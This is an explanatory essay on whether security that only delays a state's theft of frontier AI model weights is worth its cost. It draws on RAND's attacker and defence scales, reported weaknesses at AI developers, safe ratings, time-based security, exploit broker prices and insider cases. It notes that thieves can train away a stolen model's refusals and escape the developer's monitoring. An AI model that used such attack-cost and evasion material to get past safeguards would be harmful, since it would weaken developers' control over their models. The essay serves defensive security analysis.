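# Delaying the theft of AI model weights: what security is worth if a state can eventually succeed

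## What are model weights, and how well are they protected from states?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns a user's text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them together with the weights in a fixed order to produce a score for every word that might come next. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers run the model on an enormous amount of text, measure the error in each prediction, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of words, the weights encode nearly everything the model can do.

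Anyone with a model's weights file and enough chips can run the model, so the file is an obvious target for spies. This is especially true for a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability at the time. Many security experts doubt that a company can keep such a file from a determined, top-tier state. Security could still be worthwhile if they are right, because a defence that eventually fails may make the attacker spend money and time and lose agents, and a model stolen late may be worth less than the same model stolen early. How much less, and whether the difference justifies the expense, is disputed.

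Ordinary customers send text to the developer's servers and get text back, but they never receive the weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 and obtained an access key to several models. These included the then-unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of it. Because the contractors had not obtained the weights, they could no longer use the models once the key stopped working, whereas a thief with the weights would still have had a model.

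### What a thief gets, and what is still missing

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the standard study of the subject. It concentrates on the weights because all the expensive ingredients of a model go into them, including computing power, training data and improvements in method. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and that GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing). Anyone who copies the weights avoids having to assemble all of this again. The sums have grown since, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report, says the leading companies invest billions of dollars in developing their models.

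Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND estimates that it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes (about four tokens to every three words). At that price, the $78 million spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens, or over 11 trillion words. Prices differ for newer models, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it makes a single file of weights worth an intelligence operation to steal.

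The thief still needs chips, the model's architecture, and software to run it. RAND puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes, while a single leading AI chip holds a few hundred gigabytes at most. Even one working copy therefore has to be spread over a group of chips, which a state can manage but a hobbyist probably cannot. Serving many users takes far more chips. The architecture specifies how many layers of calculation the model has, how large they are, and how they connect. RAND considers it harder to protect than the weights. An engineer can memorize it, many employees need to know it, and an attacker might work it out from the structure of the weights. The software has to load the weights and divide the work among the chips. A competent team can write it, and the spread of open-weight models, which anyone may download, has made such software common.

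A thief who steals a model's weights escapes the safeguards on the developer's servers, which include the filters that screen dangerous requests, the logs and the power to ban an account. The model's trained tendency to refuse requests is stored in the weights, but anyone who has them can train it away. RAND calls abuse of a stolen model without restrictions or monitoring "eminently feasible".

The owner also cannot get the file back once it has leaked. RAND counts at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time: a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral that surfaced in early 2024. Neither leak required a state attacker. In each, the file seems to have got out through someone to whom the developer or its customer had given access.

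Two properties of model weights help a defender. The weights are a very large file, so copying them is easier to notice or obstruct than copying a page of design notes. And although many people and programs use the weights every day, few need to read the whole file, so a developer can provide an interface that lets them run the model without being able to copy it. But a commercial model has to be online at all hours, which rules out the simplest protection, keeping the weights in a locked room with no outside network connection.

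### RAND's two scales

How well a developer's weights are protected depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND therefore ranks attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at a given security level can probably thwart attackers of the same number. The budget listed for each attacker level is the maximum for one specific operation.

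| Attacker | Who typically operates at this level | People | Time | Budget | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and untargeted mass attacks | 1 | Days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority jobs | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 10 | Months | $1 million | SL3 |
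| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups and many intelligence agencies, on standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their handful of top priorities | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

Besides more money and people, attackers from OC4 upwards have a state's other resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, and can combine hacking with spies and physical break-ins. RAND assumes that OC5 attackers also have skills years ahead of anything publicly known and access built up over decades.

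An OC4 operation at its $10 million ceiling would have cost about an eighth as much as training GPT-4. An OC5 operation at its ceiling would have cost nearly thirteen times as much as the training, so a state that had to spend that much to steal GPT-4 would have done better to train its own model, provided it had the chips and the know-how. When development costs run into the billions, the comparison favours theft again. Making theft more expensive than training is the simplest form of cost imposition, which means defending so that an attack takes more money, time, people or risk, whether or not it is stopped.

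RAND drew mainly on interviews with 32 experts: 14 in senior roles at frontier AI companies (8 of them in information security), 6 information security specialists in government national security posts, 6 from the security industry, 4 independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and 2 specialists in insider threats. RAND then compiled 38 attack vectors, or routes by which someone might reach the weights. It included a route if there was evidence that it had been used, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several of them reported uses that are not public. The experts estimated how feasible each route would be for each of the five classes of attacker, then reviewed the provisional scores, raised objections, and debated them in workshops.

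The scores are rough averages of expert judgement, not measurements. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND reports that they sometimes disagreed significantly. It also describes the five classes as thresholds along a continuum. The ratings also don't show how long a system would delay a stronger attacker. Read literally, an SL3 rating means that a system will probably hold against ten professionals working for some months on $1 million. It doesn't show whether a hundred professionals backed by a state would need a week or most of a year.

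A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so an attacker can use it until they discover it. A zero-day chain links several of these flaws, because one is seldom enough to reach the target. Zero-days have become easier to find. Anthropic's Mythos Preview identified thousands of them during internal testing, in every major operating system and web browser, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

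An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee, a contractor or a supplier's technician, who steals or helps a thief out of greed, grievance, conviction or fear. Insiders matter because they are already past most of the defences, and because a state can recruit, threaten or plant them.

### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies sit at or just below SL3. By RAND's definitions, that is roughly enough to keep out criminal syndicates but not even a standard operation by a leading state. The fullest retelling of the newspaper's report is *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

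Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has looked into how well the two companies protect themselves, said on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on cybersecurity does not match what they say about the risks of AI. She thinks the law should require more of them. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen wants the government to contribute too, with classified threat assessments and specialist expertise.

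Anthropic disputed how the story characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about precision, because an outsider cannot see all of a company's controls or weaknesses. The true security level might be somewhat higher or lower than the reported one.

It does little to weaken the main finding, though, because Anthropic had already said much the same about itself. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its protections are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It declared sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use novel zero-day chains out of scope, and added that no frontier developer currently meets that bar. The protections are called ASL-3, which is a level on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's, despite the similar name. The list of attackers is close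 to RAND's OC3. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders may help explain the words "just below", since RAND includes insiders among the threats an SL3 system should withstand. The public evidence on OpenAI is thinner. It consists of the two unnamed sources, Rosen's judgement, and a competitor's remark about frontier developers in general.

The same risk report lists ten security controls, which ai.rud.is summarizes. They include limits on how much data can leave the network, a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, a ban on running unapproved programs, physical security keys, and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten. A state would have to get around each control.

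Anthropic also expects protecting weights to become harder, for reasons that apply to its competitors too. New computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more targets. AI models, which attackers can use, are improving faster than defences mature. As developers close legitimate routes to a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers' identities or hindering distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

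Buildings are a weakness too. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 study, circulated inside the White House, which concluded that all the new American data centres, on which companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, are vulnerable to Chinese espionage.

AI companies have begun to recruit from American intelligence agencies to counter state espionage (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It hopes and expects that its weights are now highly protected against "most attackers", but says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

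The roadmap also gives evidence about whether a company could make its security much stronger. For real protection against states, Rosen recommends measures that include cutting systems off from outside networks. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that after early discussions it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes of isolated environments, mostly to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in them in the near future. It had not put as much effort into physical security. Anthropic's doubts about isolation have therefore eased, but building prototypes still leaves a company far from able to hold off an OC5 operation for years.

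Opinions differ on what this gap implies. Some think a developer could keep out even a state's top-priority operation if it isolated its systems, policed its suppliers and staff, and accepted government help. Others think delay is worthwhile even without prevention, because the attacker loses the time, exploits and agents that a theft uses up, and the stolen model is older by the time it comes into use. Sceptics think delay is worth little, since a rival can catch up much of the way by other means and a lead of a few months may only intensify a race.

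## Where else does security aim at delay or cost instead of prevention?

Safe makers have long assumed that a burglar with enough time and the right tools will get in. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) explains that safes differ in how long they take to open, what resources that requires, and how much evidence it leaves. Computer scientists borrowed parts of this approach in the 1970s, and the United States now applies a version of it to foreign states in its cyber strategy.

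### Safes rated in minutes

UL, an American safety-testing organisation, rates burglary safes by how many minutes they resist attack. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) includes the class TL-15, and the next class up is TL-30. For TL-15, two testers attack the door and front face for 15 minutes with common mechanical and electrical hand tools. The safe fails if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through it, according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*. For TL-30, they get 30 minutes and can also use cutting wheels and power saws (American Security Safes, *A TL Rated Safe Guide*). The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe. A real burglary takes far longer, according to the dealer Safe and Vault Store, because burglars stop and start and change tools.

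The fifteen-minute test favours the attacker, who has expert skill, the best commercial equipment and a laboratory to work in. The US government rates some of its containers at zero minutes against force, yet Blaze says that opening one in the field may take an hour or more. He also warns that a rating is not a guarantee, because someone may later invent a faster tool. The ratings are mainly useful for comparing safes.

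A heavy door also adds little protection to a safe with a poor lock. Most commercial safes have what UL calls a Group 2 combination lock, which an expert can open without leaving a trace by studying how the dial behaves. A Group 1 lock should hold off the same expert for at least 20 hours. Someone who pays for a TL-30 door but accepts a Group 2 lock gets delay only against burglars who don't know the technique. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it spends heavily on blocking one of the 38 routes to the weights that RAND identified and neglects an easier one.

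Some expensive safes use uncertainty to slow down experts. They contain plates of tempered glass, and breaking one with a drill releases extra bolts that jam the door. If the manufacturer puts the plates in a different place in each safe, a burglar who has studied the model still has to take a slower route through more hardened steel.

Whether a break-in leaves evidence also matters. Safe technicians call an entry surreptitious if it leaves no trace, covert if only an expert inspection would find the traces, and forced if the damage is obvious. For safes that hold secrets, Blaze considers prompt discovery of a break-in almost as important as preventing it.

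### Work factor

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out eight principles for protecting information in computers. They added two from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. One was the work factor, which compares the cost of getting around a protection with the likely attacker's resources.

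Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone typing a guess at a terminal every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all. A computer making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second. The password is adequate against the typist but useless against the computer, so its strength can only be judged against a particular attacker. RAND pairs security levels with attackers for the same reason.

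Saltzer and Schroeder also saw why the calculation often fails. Many computer protections can't be defeated by a systematic search like trying every password. An attacker instead has to wait for a hardware fault or find a programmer's mistake, and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take. Researchers have since built statistical models of this time to compromise. A safe tester can measure how fast a drill goes through steel because the properties of steel are well understood, but a security team testing software may miss a flaw that an attacker finds next month.

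The other borrowed principle was that a break-in should leave a record. Saltzer and Schroeder imagined an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily smash the cabinet, but the owner will see the damage, and an army that knows it has lost a battle plan can draw up a new one. They noted that computer designers seldom relied on this principle, because a clever intruder can undo the damage and erase the record. A record would help an AI developer even less than it helps the army, because even if the developer learned that a state had its weights, it couldn't alter the stolen copy.

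### Time-based security

The security consultant Winn Schwartau put detection and response into the calculation. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, offered formulas for practitioners, and the main one is a short inequality:

P > D + R

P is the protection time, or how long the defences hold. D is the time it takes to detect the attack, and R is the time it takes to react and stop it. If P is greater than D + R, the defender stops the attacker before the defences give way.

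In a later account, Schwartau works through a robbery at a jeweller's. The plate-glass window breaks at the first blow, so P is zero. The alarm detects the break within a second. Dialling the police takes 20 seconds, and the police take 20 seconds to judge the call and another 20 to send a car. The car needs at least a minute to arrive. D + R is therefore at least 121 seconds, and the robbers can take whatever they can carry in that time.

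Suppose the jeweller fits a window that withstands a hammer for three minutes, with an alarm that goes off at the first blow. P is then 180 seconds, and the police arrive while the robbers are still outside. A cheaper window that holds for 90 seconds fails the inequality, but it cuts the robbers' time inside from 121 seconds to 31. They will probably steal less, so a defence can be worth buying even if it doesn't prevent the theft.

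For computer networks, Schwartau sets P, the time the protections hold, to zero, because nobody knows how long they will last against a new attack. He then adds up the detection and response times. If software detects an intrusion in 10 seconds, the alert takes two minutes to reach someone, that person takes five minutes to get to a screen, and the repair takes two minutes, the intruder has had 9 minutes and 10 seconds. The owner should ask how much damage someone could do in that time. These figures are optimistic, since Schwartau mentions cases in which it took up to 64 hours to notify anyone.

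The contractors who used Anthropic's models without authorisation in April 2026 had access for roughly two weeks, nearly all of it before Anthropic noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's response took 90 minutes, less than half a percent of that time. Halving the response time would have shortened their access by 45 minutes at most, while noticing the intrusion after one day would have shortened it by almost two weeks.

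Sometimes detection is fast but the response is slow. In February 2014 one of the pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked the plane and told ground control, so detection was immediate. The Swiss air force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays, so the plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning without a Swiss fighter escort.

Military engineers also plan the layout of a site around delay. According to *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, an American military handbook, the total delay should equal the time the guards need to respond. Designers add up the time an intruder needs to get through each barrier and move between barriers, starting when a sensor first detects the intruder. A thick wall outside the first sensor therefore adds nothing to the total. Likewise, obstacles slow down a hacker who has not set off an alarm, but the defender isn't using that time to respond.

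### Raising costs for another state

Police can arrest a jewel thief, but they usually can't arrest a hacker who works for a foreign intelligence service. Governments therefore also try to deter other states from attacking. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, where good defences persuade an attacker that an attack will probably fail or cost too much, from deterrence by punishment, where the attacker expects to suffer for it afterwards. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) argues that defence and resilience alone have proved inadequate against cyberattacks. It proposes sanctions, indictments, countermeasures and diplomatic measures as consequences for attackers.

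In 2018 the United States adopted a more active approach. In April US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, published a new vision of "persistent action", which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised as too aggressive. The White House's *National Cyber Strategy*, published later that year, said that adversaries had acted "without paying costs likely to deter future cyber aggression". Under Cyber Command's doctrine, now known as persistent engagement, American operators continuously seek out and disrupt hostile hackers instead of waiting for them to attack. They try to spoil the adversary's operation while it is under way, which differs from both pure denial and the threat of later punishment.

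The theory behind it includes a larger claim, which *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, 2026) describes and disputes. According to the theory, states are in constant contact in cyberspace, so restraint just gives the other side the initiative. Rivals supposedly learn where the limits are by repeatedly acting and reacting, and their conflict becomes more predictable.

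Supporters could point to an early success, an American operation that reportedly disrupted Russian interference around the 2018 congressional elections. According to a commentary in Lawfare, a national security publication, the operation appeared to have reduced the risk without blowback, but it was unclear whether it would deter later attacks. There is much better evidence that such efforts can stop a single interference operation than that they can persuade a state to give up interfering.

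Imposing costs on adversaries remains official U.S. policy in 2026. The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises to use every instrument of national power to "raise the costs for their aggression." It also promises to secure the data, infrastructure and models behind America's lead in AI. The strategy names neither China nor Russia. Its six pillars mirror earlier policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026).

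The larger change is that private firms are being brought in to do the disrupting. Harding (2026) writes in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* that the administration has directed them to conduct offensive cyber operations. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued in September that letting businesses help deter cybercrime would benefit all Americans, Geller (2026) reports in *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*. The memo is aimed at criminals, so it is not yet a policy for stopping foreign intelligence services.

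The U.S. government has mostly used court orders and seizures against Chinese state hackers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China* lists three such actions. In 2024 the authorities disabled a network of thousands of hijacked devices, in 2025 they removed malware from more than 4,000 American computers, and in August 2026 they seized platforms that hackers had used to target NASA and the Federal Reserve.

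Punishing another state can also hurt the punisher's own interests. In December 2025 the White House backed away from sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over a huge hacking campaign against critical infrastructure, reportedly to preserve a trade truce, according to Just Security's *America’s Cyber Retreat Is Undermining Indo-Pacific Security* (2025). A spy agency that expects a government to put other interests first in this way has less reason to fear its next threat of sanctions.

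### The fall in Chinese intrusions around 2015

The best-documented case of a state hacking less after the consequences grew is China in the mid-2010s. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of companies for commercial gain. Nine months later, the American security firm FireEye published a study of 72 groups it suspected were based in China. It had found 262 successful break-ins over roughly three years, 182 of them in the United States, according to The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016).

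FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that FireEye counted more than 70 Chinese intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. FireEye had tracked about 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but between September 2015 and June 2016 it saw only 13 of them break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the drop at 90% in two years and quoted security executives and government advisers who thought China was keeping its promise.

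The timing doesn't fit that explanation very well. In FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), the decline begins in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye, as quoted in domain-b's *Chinese hacking activity drops after public scrutiny, US pressure* (2016), suspected a mixture of Xi's military reforms, the public exposure of Chinese operations, and action by the US government. It thought the agreement had made only a small difference. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, wrote that the report did not prove the deal was working.

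American pressure still probably deserves part of the credit for the decline. In 2014 the Justice Department indicted five hackers from a Chinese army unit for commercial espionage. John Carlin, who oversaw the department's work against economic espionage, later recounted the case, as MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* describes. Obama then signed an order that allowed sanctions on individual hackers, and he was reportedly preparing to use it against China. According to SecurityWeek, FireEye saw an even sharper drop in the run-up to the two presidents' meeting, so China may have been responding to the threat of sanctions before it signed anything.

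The military reforms are harder to rule out. If Xi was bringing scattered hacking units under central control, many of them may have stopped freelancing for reasons that had nothing to do with Washington. Also, FireEye could count only the break-ins it found, so if the remaining hackers became more careful, its count would fall faster than the spying did. At the time, the FireEye analyst Will Glass thought China was recalculating how to use cyber espionage, not "packing up and going home".

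The decline did not last, whatever its cause. In remarks that WestExec reproduces, Lisa Monaco, formerly Obama's homeland security adviser, called the agreement a major accomplishment. But she said Chinese activity had since surged again and that deterrence has to be sustained.

The episode is decent evidence that political and legal pressure can reduce a state's commercial hacking for a while. Because that pressure came from prosecutors and diplomats, not from the companies under attack, it is poor evidence that better defences would have the same effect. The episode also concerned only commercial spying. In *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, Segal (2022) told a congressional commission that the two governments still disagreed about whether industrial cyber espionage is legitimate. A frontier model has both commercial and military uses, so even a state that kept a promise not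 to spy for commercial gain could steal one and justify the theft on national security grounds.

### Doubts about cost imposition

Healey and Snyder judge persistent engagement by whether state attacks have become fewer or less severe. After eight years, they see no obvious reduction, and they note that Cyber Command's reports to Congress list dozens of activities but no case of an adversary backing down. They allow that some successes may be secret. Attacks might also have grown even faster without the doctrine, which nobody can observe. But a policy that was supposed to bring stability should have produced some visible sign of it by now.

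They also doubt that the economics favour the defender. On one standard account, rivalries become stable when a dollar spent on defence more than offsets a dollar spent on attack. They see no such advantage for defence in cyberspace. They attribute China's sharp drop in hacking to sustained political pressure, not to any military operation.

*The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, similarly concludes that American deterrence has not changed China's behaviour, and that offensive operations have disrupted individual campaigns without doing much damage to China's overall capacity. The Council's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* describes cyber operations as serving Beijing's core interests, from acquiring technology to preparing for war. A state will accept large losses to pursue such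 interests, which helps to explain these results.

In *Not Out of Control*, Herpig (2026) thinks Beijing tolerates loose behaviour by its hackers because it comes with operating at scale, and that this will probably change only when tolerating the behaviour is worse for Beijing than ending it. The same reasoning applies to the theft of weights, where a higher cost deters a state only if it makes the theft no longer worthwhile. If a model is worth $2 billion to a state, a twentyfold increase in the cost of stealing it, from $10 million to $200 million, still leaves the theft worth far more than it costs.

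These sceptics mainly doubt that costs will change a rival's mind, and most of them still want stronger defences. Healey and Snyder consider building fortifications a more natural response than striking back. The Cato Institute recommends hardening targets and sharing intelligence. Ferren and colleagues expect China to keep finding ways in, but think the United States can make itself "a far costlier target".

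The argument for delaying the theft of weights doesn't depend on that idea. In the $2 billion example, the state goes ahead anyway, but it may need longer to do the harder job, especially if skilled people and zero-days are scarcer than money. The experience with safes suggests how to judge whether that extra time is worth anything.

### When delay protects anything

A TL-30 safe is rated to resist a burglar's tools for 30 minutes. That delay is useful in a shop with an alarm and a police station nearby, because someone will come to stop the burglar. The same safe protects very little in an abandoned building, where the burglar can spend an hour on the door, go home for a better saw and come back the next night.

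A developer's security team can stop the theft of model weights by cutting the connection or locking the account, but only until a complete copy has left the network. Beyond allowing time for this response, delay helps only if the weights lose value in the meantime, as a battle plan does once the battle is over. Weights lose some of their value as newer models overtake them, but a stolen model can still do everything it could do on the day of the theft. A defence that holds off a state for six months is therefore worth paying for if someone is likely to notice the attack during those months, or if the model will matter much less by the end of them.

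## What does a state use up when the easy ways in are closed?

A state that wants an AI developer's weights will try the easiest routes first, since they take almost no resources. RAND's list of these includes flaws that already have a patch, exposed passwords, and spare copies of sensitive files on less secure machines. Once the developer has closed them, the state has to draw on zero-day exploits, people with inside access, and its ability to go unnoticed, all of which it also needs for other work.

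### Exploits

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, for instance to run the attacker's program on someone else's machine. A zero-day exploit works even against a target that installs every update, because no patch exists yet. But each use can leave traces on a machine the defender controls, such as a crash report, an odd file or an unexplained connection. If an analyst traces these back to the flaw and tells the software's maker, the maker issues a patch. The exploit then stops working against everyone who installs the patch, so a spy agency that uses it against thirty targets can lose it through a mistake at one of them.

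Something like this happened in 2023, when the Russian security company Kaspersky noticed strange traffic from iPhones on its office Wi-Fi. Someone had been sending its staff iMessages with an invisible attachment that took over the phone without the owner touching anything. The attack chained four zero-days, and the campaign, which Kaspersky named Operation Triangulation, had left traces going back to 2019. Russia's security service blamed American intelligence. Kaspersky named nobody, though the skill and money involved suggest a state. Kaspersky was an especially risky target because so many of its staff look for this sort of attack. Apple patched all four flaws that year, so the attackers could no longer use the chain against any updated iPhone.

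The best public data on how long such flaws last come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017). They obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. Over half of the exploits were still not publicly known when the data ended. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after initial discovery. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stock.

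Exploits were also quick to build. Once BUSBY's researchers found a usable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit, and only a tenth of the exploits took more than 90 days. Ablon and Bogart concluded that a serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the sample is small and possibly unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws become public, while critics of government stockpiles worry more about rival spies finding the same flaws in secret. The second limitation hardly matters here, because a state loses its exploit when the flaw becomes public and people patch it, whether or not other spies knew about it. The age of the data is a bigger problem, because the data end long before AI could find flaws.

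A chain of exploits is more fragile than a single exploit. If each flaw has a 5.7% chance of coming to light in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one flaw in a chain of four comes to light that year is 1 − 0.943⁴, or 21%. A developer that adds a layer of defence, forcing the attacker to add another exploit, also shortens the time the attacker can rely on the whole chain.

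Phone makers seem to have forced attackers to use more flaws per attack. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's annual review of zero-days, found several phone attacks in 2025 that needed three or more flaws, and suggests this is partly because phones now have better internal barriers. It also found that attacks on browsers fell to a record low, which it attributes partly to hardening and partly to attackers hiding better.

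Exploit prices vary widely. *Edge Under Siege*, by TrendAI, the business arm of the security company Trend Micro, compiled public price lists from early 2026. The fullest list comes from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates. Such brokers usually resell exploits to government agencies and their contractors, according to 9to5Mac.

| What the exploit does | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
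| Takes over an iPhone with no action by the owner | $5–7 million |
| Takes over an Android phone with no action by the owner | $5 million |
| Takes over a desktop computer through the Chrome browser | $1.5 million |
| Breaks out of a virtual machine (VMware ESXi or Hyper-V) | $500,000 |
| Turns an ordinary Linux account into full control | $100,000 |
| Runs code on a Cisco or Fortinet network device | $100,000 |

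These are advertised offers, and nobody outside the trade knows how often a seller gets the full amount. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) doesn't count them as confirmed sales, nor does it count the famous $20 million offer from the broker Operation Zero. There is better evidence for the $900,000 that the firm Azimuth reportedly received for unlocking the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California.

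Even so, the list gives a rough idea of what it would cost to reach a server that holds model weights. An attacker might need to get through a firewall, take full control of a Linux machine, and break out of a virtual machine. At Crowdfense's prices, exploits for all three cost $700,000. That is most of the $1 million that RAND allows an OC3 operation, but only 7% of the $10 million for OC4. Attacking a real data centre would probably require more exploits, along with people to test and combine them. But these prices alone won't stop a state, and TrendAI calls exploits for firewalls and similar devices "affordable enough to burn".

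Prices for phone exploits show that defenders can change this. The broker Zerodium's last known offer for an iPhone exploit chain was $2 million, well under half of Crowdfense's. ForkLog attributes the increase partly to new buyers with more money and partly to faster updates from Apple and Google, which shortened the useful life of an exploit. Firewall makers haven't yet achieved anything similar.

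Exploits look scarcer when judged by counts of those in use than by their prices. Google counted 90 zero-days in use in 2025, against 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Charrier and colleagues attributed at least 10 of the 2025 total to Chinese state-linked spies, twice as many as the year before. China almost certainly used more, because Google can count only the zero-days that someone has caught. If it used only those 10, using three or four on a single AI developer would take 30–40% of a year's supply.

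### People

A state can avoid much of this by finding someone who already has access. The human routes RAND describes include bribery, extortion and planting someone in a job. Its experts disagreed about many of the more exotic attacks, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

Recruiting an insider is slow. An intelligence officer has to identify an employee with the right access and some reason to help, get to know that person, and eventually make a request that the employee may report. Planting someone takes longer, since the candidate must be good enough for a leading AI company to hire and then has to wait for a useful assignment, which the state doesn't control. Coercion, for example through threats to relatives back home, can be faster, but a frightened source may confess. BUSBY could turn a known flaw into an exploit in about three weeks, which is too little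 time to get an engineer into a position of trust.

A developer can also make it harder to recruit an insider by letting fewer people copy the weights. Among a thousand people with that access, a recruiter needs to find only one who is short of money or angry at a manager, but among twenty there may be no such person. Requiring two people to approve access, as Anthropic does, increases the state's risk of exposure. Suppose one employee in five would report an approach. Approaching one person then carries a 20% risk of exposure, and approaching two, the minimum if the state needs two insiders, carries a 36% risk.

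When the defender catches an insider, the state loses that person's access. Investigators may also identify the officer who ran the insider, how the two communicated, and other agents recruited the same way. The employer will probably tighten its checks, which makes the next attempt harder.

The best-known case in AI matches this pattern only in part. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Justice Department, he began copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers in May 2022. He pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded more than a thousand files to a personal account over about a year. At the time he was secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it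 look as though he was at work. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

Ding seems to have been a volunteer. Prosecutors argued that he meant to benefit China, but they did not present him as an agent recruited and trained by Chinese intelligence. So China lost little when the FBI caught him. His career ended, and he faced up to 15 years in prison on each espionage count. The threat of prison may deter other engineers, but it does little to hurt a state that benefits from what volunteers bring it.

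His method would also have failed with model weights, because several terabytes is too much to paste into a notes app. That makes design documents easier for an insider to steal than weights.

### Stealth

A defence can also make an attacker easier to detect. An intruder who has to probe several internal systems, switch off a monitoring program and copy a huge file looks much less like an employee than one who finds a valid password.

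A noisy attack warns the developer, perhaps in time to cut the connection. Even if the warning comes late, the developer can find the route and close it. This matters because a state that stole one model undetected could use the same route to steal the next. Once detected, the state has to find a new way in for each later model, and its stolen copy gets older in the meantime.

Noise also helps investigators work out who is responsible, though they can get this wrong. In August 2025 the hacker magazine Phrack published an analysis of files from a state hacker's workstation and attributed them to Kimsuky, a North Korean group. TrendAI and two other security firms later concluded that the hacker was more likely working for China and imitating North Korean methods. The hacker had been idle on Chinese holidays and relied on Chinese websites. If analysts can disagree about the country even with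 files from the attacker's own machine, a developer with a few logs may struggle to persuade a government to retaliate. Governments have often been reluctant to punish China even when they were sure it was responsible.

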